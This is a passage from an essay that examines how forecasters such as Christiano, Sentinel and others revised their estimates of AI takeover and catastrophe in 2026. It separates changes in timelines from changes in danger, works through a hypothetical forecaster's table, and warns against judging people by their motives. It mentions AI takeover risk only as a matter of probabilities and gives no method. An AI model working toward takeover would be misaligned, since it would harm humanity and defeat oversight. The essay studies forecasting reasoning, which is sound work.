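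The change in when superintelligence is expected could account for much more. Suppose someone kept the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives at 30%, but raised the chance of it arriving in the coming year from 3% to 33%. Their estimate of catastrophe for that year would rise from about 1% to 10%, even though they thought AI no more dangerous than before. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the lectures as a warning about our "rapidly collapsing safety timeline", a phrase that combines the change in timing with the change in danger.

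Like Young, Christiano gave a mixture of new and old reasons. He told Patel that the prospect of very powerful AI had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". He also cited immature methods of judging risk and the companies' weak security, which would let others steal a system that its makers wanted to hold back. Those problems existed in 2023. They may matter more now that there is less time to fix them, but he did not say how much of the rise he attributes to each reason. Most of the people who became less worried left out the same information, and without it no one can properly test the reasons against the size of the change.

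The mood that autumn may also have influenced him. He gave his first lecture the day before Lifland and colleagues published their much shorter timelines, so he can't have been reacting to their post, but he and they were responding to the same signs of faster research. A reader who raises an estimate separately for METR's report, the AI Futures Project and Christiano may therefore count one piece of evidence three times. Someone lowering an estimate could make the same mistake.

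It is hard to tell which way his interests would bias him, because he heads an alignment research organisation, which benefits when people worry about AI, and had just joined the board of OpenAI, which benefits when they worry less. His tone has changed at least as much as his published figures. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, introduced the same subject to researchers as "a little bit on the crazier end".

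Christiano's statements allow a removal test. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that companies should stop their work on algorithms immediately. He told Patel that they should pause it until they can secure their models and research. If they paused it, his estimate for the next year should fall well below 10%.

### Sentinel and the forecasts that moved closer

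Sentinel, a group that watches the news for signs of global catastrophe, admitted in 2026 that its AI timelines had been too long. According to Longterm Wiki, it was founded in 2024 and is led by Nuño Sempere, who wrote the explanation of Shapley values. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

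Sentinel's revision concerns a date and is not by itself evidence about how dangerous AI is. How it should affect a catastrophe estimate depends on the estimate's deadline. Suppose Mira sees a 25% risk of catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI, and expects any catastrophe to come soon after it is built. She then learns that such AI is probably closer than she thought.

| Mira's view | Built by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | Built by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
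|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 7.5% | 80% | 20% |
| AI expected sooner | 70% | 17.5% | 84% | 21% |
| Sooner, and 30% risky for lack of preparation | 70% | 21% | 84% | 25.2% |

Shorter timelines alone more than double her estimate for 2030 but raise her estimate for 2100 by one point. To raise the 2100 estimate much further, she has to argue that having less time to prepare makes the outcome worse. That is plausible, but it is a separate claim, and she should estimate its effect separately. The same applies to anyone who became less worried because timelines lengthened.

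The word "timelines" can also refer to several different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a given capability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Two forecasters who shorten their timelines by three years may mean events that are years apart.

People can check forecasts of AI capabilities more easily than forecasts of catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd counts his own forecasts among the underestimates. Someone who shortens a timeline after such a result is responding to a measured error, but nobody who raises or lowers a p(doom) has a comparable measurement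 to cite.

People can overcorrect even when the error they are correcting has been measured. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) in effect applies the size test to the people who became more alarmed that month. METR's report is about how much AI speeds up AI research. It contains no evidence about whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every field, which may require data that is slow to collect. Much of the disagreement is about that step. Someone who gives it a 40% chance of happening in time can't put the chance of superintelligence in 2027 above 40%, even if they are certain that AI will take over AI research that year. The branch ceiling therefore limits rises in an estimate as well as falls. Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post but still thinks people are inferring too much from them.

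Mowshowitz objects that many of the November revisions responded to old news, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving. His question, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?", is a version of the counterfactual check. Forecasters who expected roughly that report had little reason to change their estimates when it came out, while those who were astonished by it, like the AI Futures Project, had more.

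The upward revisions have much the same faults as the downward ones. Carlsmith gives the direction of his change but not its size, Christiano's figures have different conditions and deadlines, and Sentinel's change is about something else. Robins's 2026 increase is better documented than any of these, but nearly all of it came from his change of method. In the 2023 study, the sceptics who raised their estimates were better at acknowledging other people's influence than the concerned participants who lowered theirs, and several said outright that others' opinions had moved them.

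### Whether the audit is a way to dismiss people

People who already think AI is very dangerous can misuse an audit of those who became less worried. Instead of answering an optimist's argument, they can point to the optimist's shareholdings, friends or good mood. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is.

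The worry is reasonable because an audit nearly always finds something to criticise. Most authors give no sizes, so a hostile reader can make "cannot be tested" sound like an accusation. Motives are just as easy to find. Leike's employer sells the models he praises, Bengio founded the organisation whose design he recommends, and Christiano's field grows when people are afraid. But if almost everyone in a debate has some motive, finding one in a particular person is very weak evidence about whether their conclusion is sound, with a Bayes factor close to 1.

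Readers should hold lowered and raised estimates to the same standard. A reader who asks Young how much each reason changed the estimate should ask Christiano too, and a reader who discounts Leike's optimism because of his employer should discount a safety researcher's alarm by a similar amount. One way to do this is to start with a revision in the direction one favors. Someone who finds Tadepalli's point about METR obvious, but the same point about well-behaved chatbots pedantic, may be judging the point by which direction it supports.

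Questions about an author's motives are relevant when a reader takes a figure on trust, but not when the reader can check the argument. Young argued that governments can control AI companies because companies have no armies. Readers can assess that argument without considering his vibes. But a reader who adopts his 1% without being able to reconstruct it is relying on his judgement, so it is fair to ask how he arrived at it. The same goes for Christiano's 10%.

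A failed test also gives the reader no reason to become more worried. Participant 2's news could not justify a fall from 60% to 30%, but 60% may have been the mistake, in which case a better account would have said so. The test can only show that the old figure, the new one and the list of reasons don't fit together. Someone who treats each failure as evidence for the pessimists' view is using the audit in the way the objection describes.

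Even a fair audit burdens people who changed their minds and explained why. Five of the concerned participants in the 2023 study kept their estimates through the same spring, and nobody asked them to justify that. If readers scrutinize every revision but ignore unchanged estimates, the safest course for a forecaster is never to announce a change. Carlsmith warns against this when he writes that consistency with one's past views is not the aim, and that it is better to say "oops". People who kept their estimates should therefore also be asked what they expected the past year to bring and whether it happened.
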